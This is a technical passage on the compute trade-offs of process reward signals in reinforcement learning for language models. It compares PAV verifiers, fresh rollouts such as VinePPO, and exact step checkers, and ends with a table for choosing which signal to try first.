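The PAV reduces the computation needed for the training run by nearly three quarters, even though the 9B verifier adds more than half to the computation for each solution. But preparing the verifier takes almost four times as much computation as the run saves. Preparation and a single run together take 8.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, about three times as many as outcome training.

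Reusing the verifier for about four runs therefore saves as much compute as building it took. The average solution length doesn't affect this result, because it scales every row equally. Tuning α can easily take more than four runs, although some of those runs would be unnecessary without α. The count also stops when the two policies are equally accurate, so it leaves out the higher accuracy that the PAV run reached later.

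Fresh rollouts need no preparation but make every update slower. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that an update with VinePPO, which uses fresh rollouts, took up to twice as long as one with PPO for the 7B model and up to five times as long for the 1.1B model. VinePPO still matched PPO's best accuracy sooner because it needed fewer updates.

| VinePPO compared with PPO | DeepSeekMath 7B | RhoMath 1.1B |
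|---|---|---|
| Reduction in updates | 2.8 times | 9 times |
| Reduction in total time | 1.51 times | 3.0 times |

VinePPO also saves the 112 GB of memory that PPO's value network and its optimiser need for a 7B model. These times are relative to PPO, not to simpler outcome methods such as GRPO, which don't train a value network or sample extra completions.

The compute needed for rollouts rises steeply with the number of steps. A rollout from an early prefix regenerates most of the solution, so $K$ rollouts from each of $H$ prefixes produce about $K(H+1)/2$ times as much text as the solution itself. With nine rollouts per prefix, that is about 50 times as much text for ten steps and 455 times as much for a hundred. A developer can reduce the compute by estimating values at only a few prefixes and giving the same advantage to every step between one chosen prefix and the next. PAV labels also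 take more compute as solutions get longer, for the same reason, but the developer only has to generate them once.

A program that judges steps can add very little time to training. Yuan and colleagues measured 98 milliseconds per move for the Sokoban search and less than half a millisecond for each of the other two games. Even the Sokoban search added only about 1.1 seconds to a training update.

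### Which signal to use

The table gives a starting point for a developer who has an answer key. Its cut-offs are judgements based on the experiments and calculations above, not measured thresholds. A base success rate of 10% is a reasonable dividing line because, at that rate, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. At a base rate of 1%, the chance is only 8%, and outcome reward gives the policy little to learn from. A suitable prover succeeds more often than the policy on these problems but still fails after bad steps.

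| Exact step checker | Base success rate | Solution length | Cost of a completion | Signal to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Any | The checker's judgements |
| No | Above 10% | Up to 20 steps | Low | Fresh rollouts by the policy at every step |
| No | Above 10% | Over 20 steps | Low | Fresh rollouts by the policy at a few prefixes |
| No | Above 10% | Any | High, for example with slow tools | Outcome reward alone |
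| No | Below 10%, suitable prover available | Up to 20 steps | Low | Fresh rollouts by the prover for one run, or a PAV for four or more |
| No | Below 10%, suitable prover available | Over 20 steps | Low | A PAV, with outcome reward and the safeguards for long runs |
| No | Below 10%, suitable prover available | Any | High | A PAV if several runs can share its labels, otherwise outcome reward on easier problems |
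| No | Below 10%, no suitable prover | Any | Any | Outcome reward on easier problems until the policy succeeds more often |
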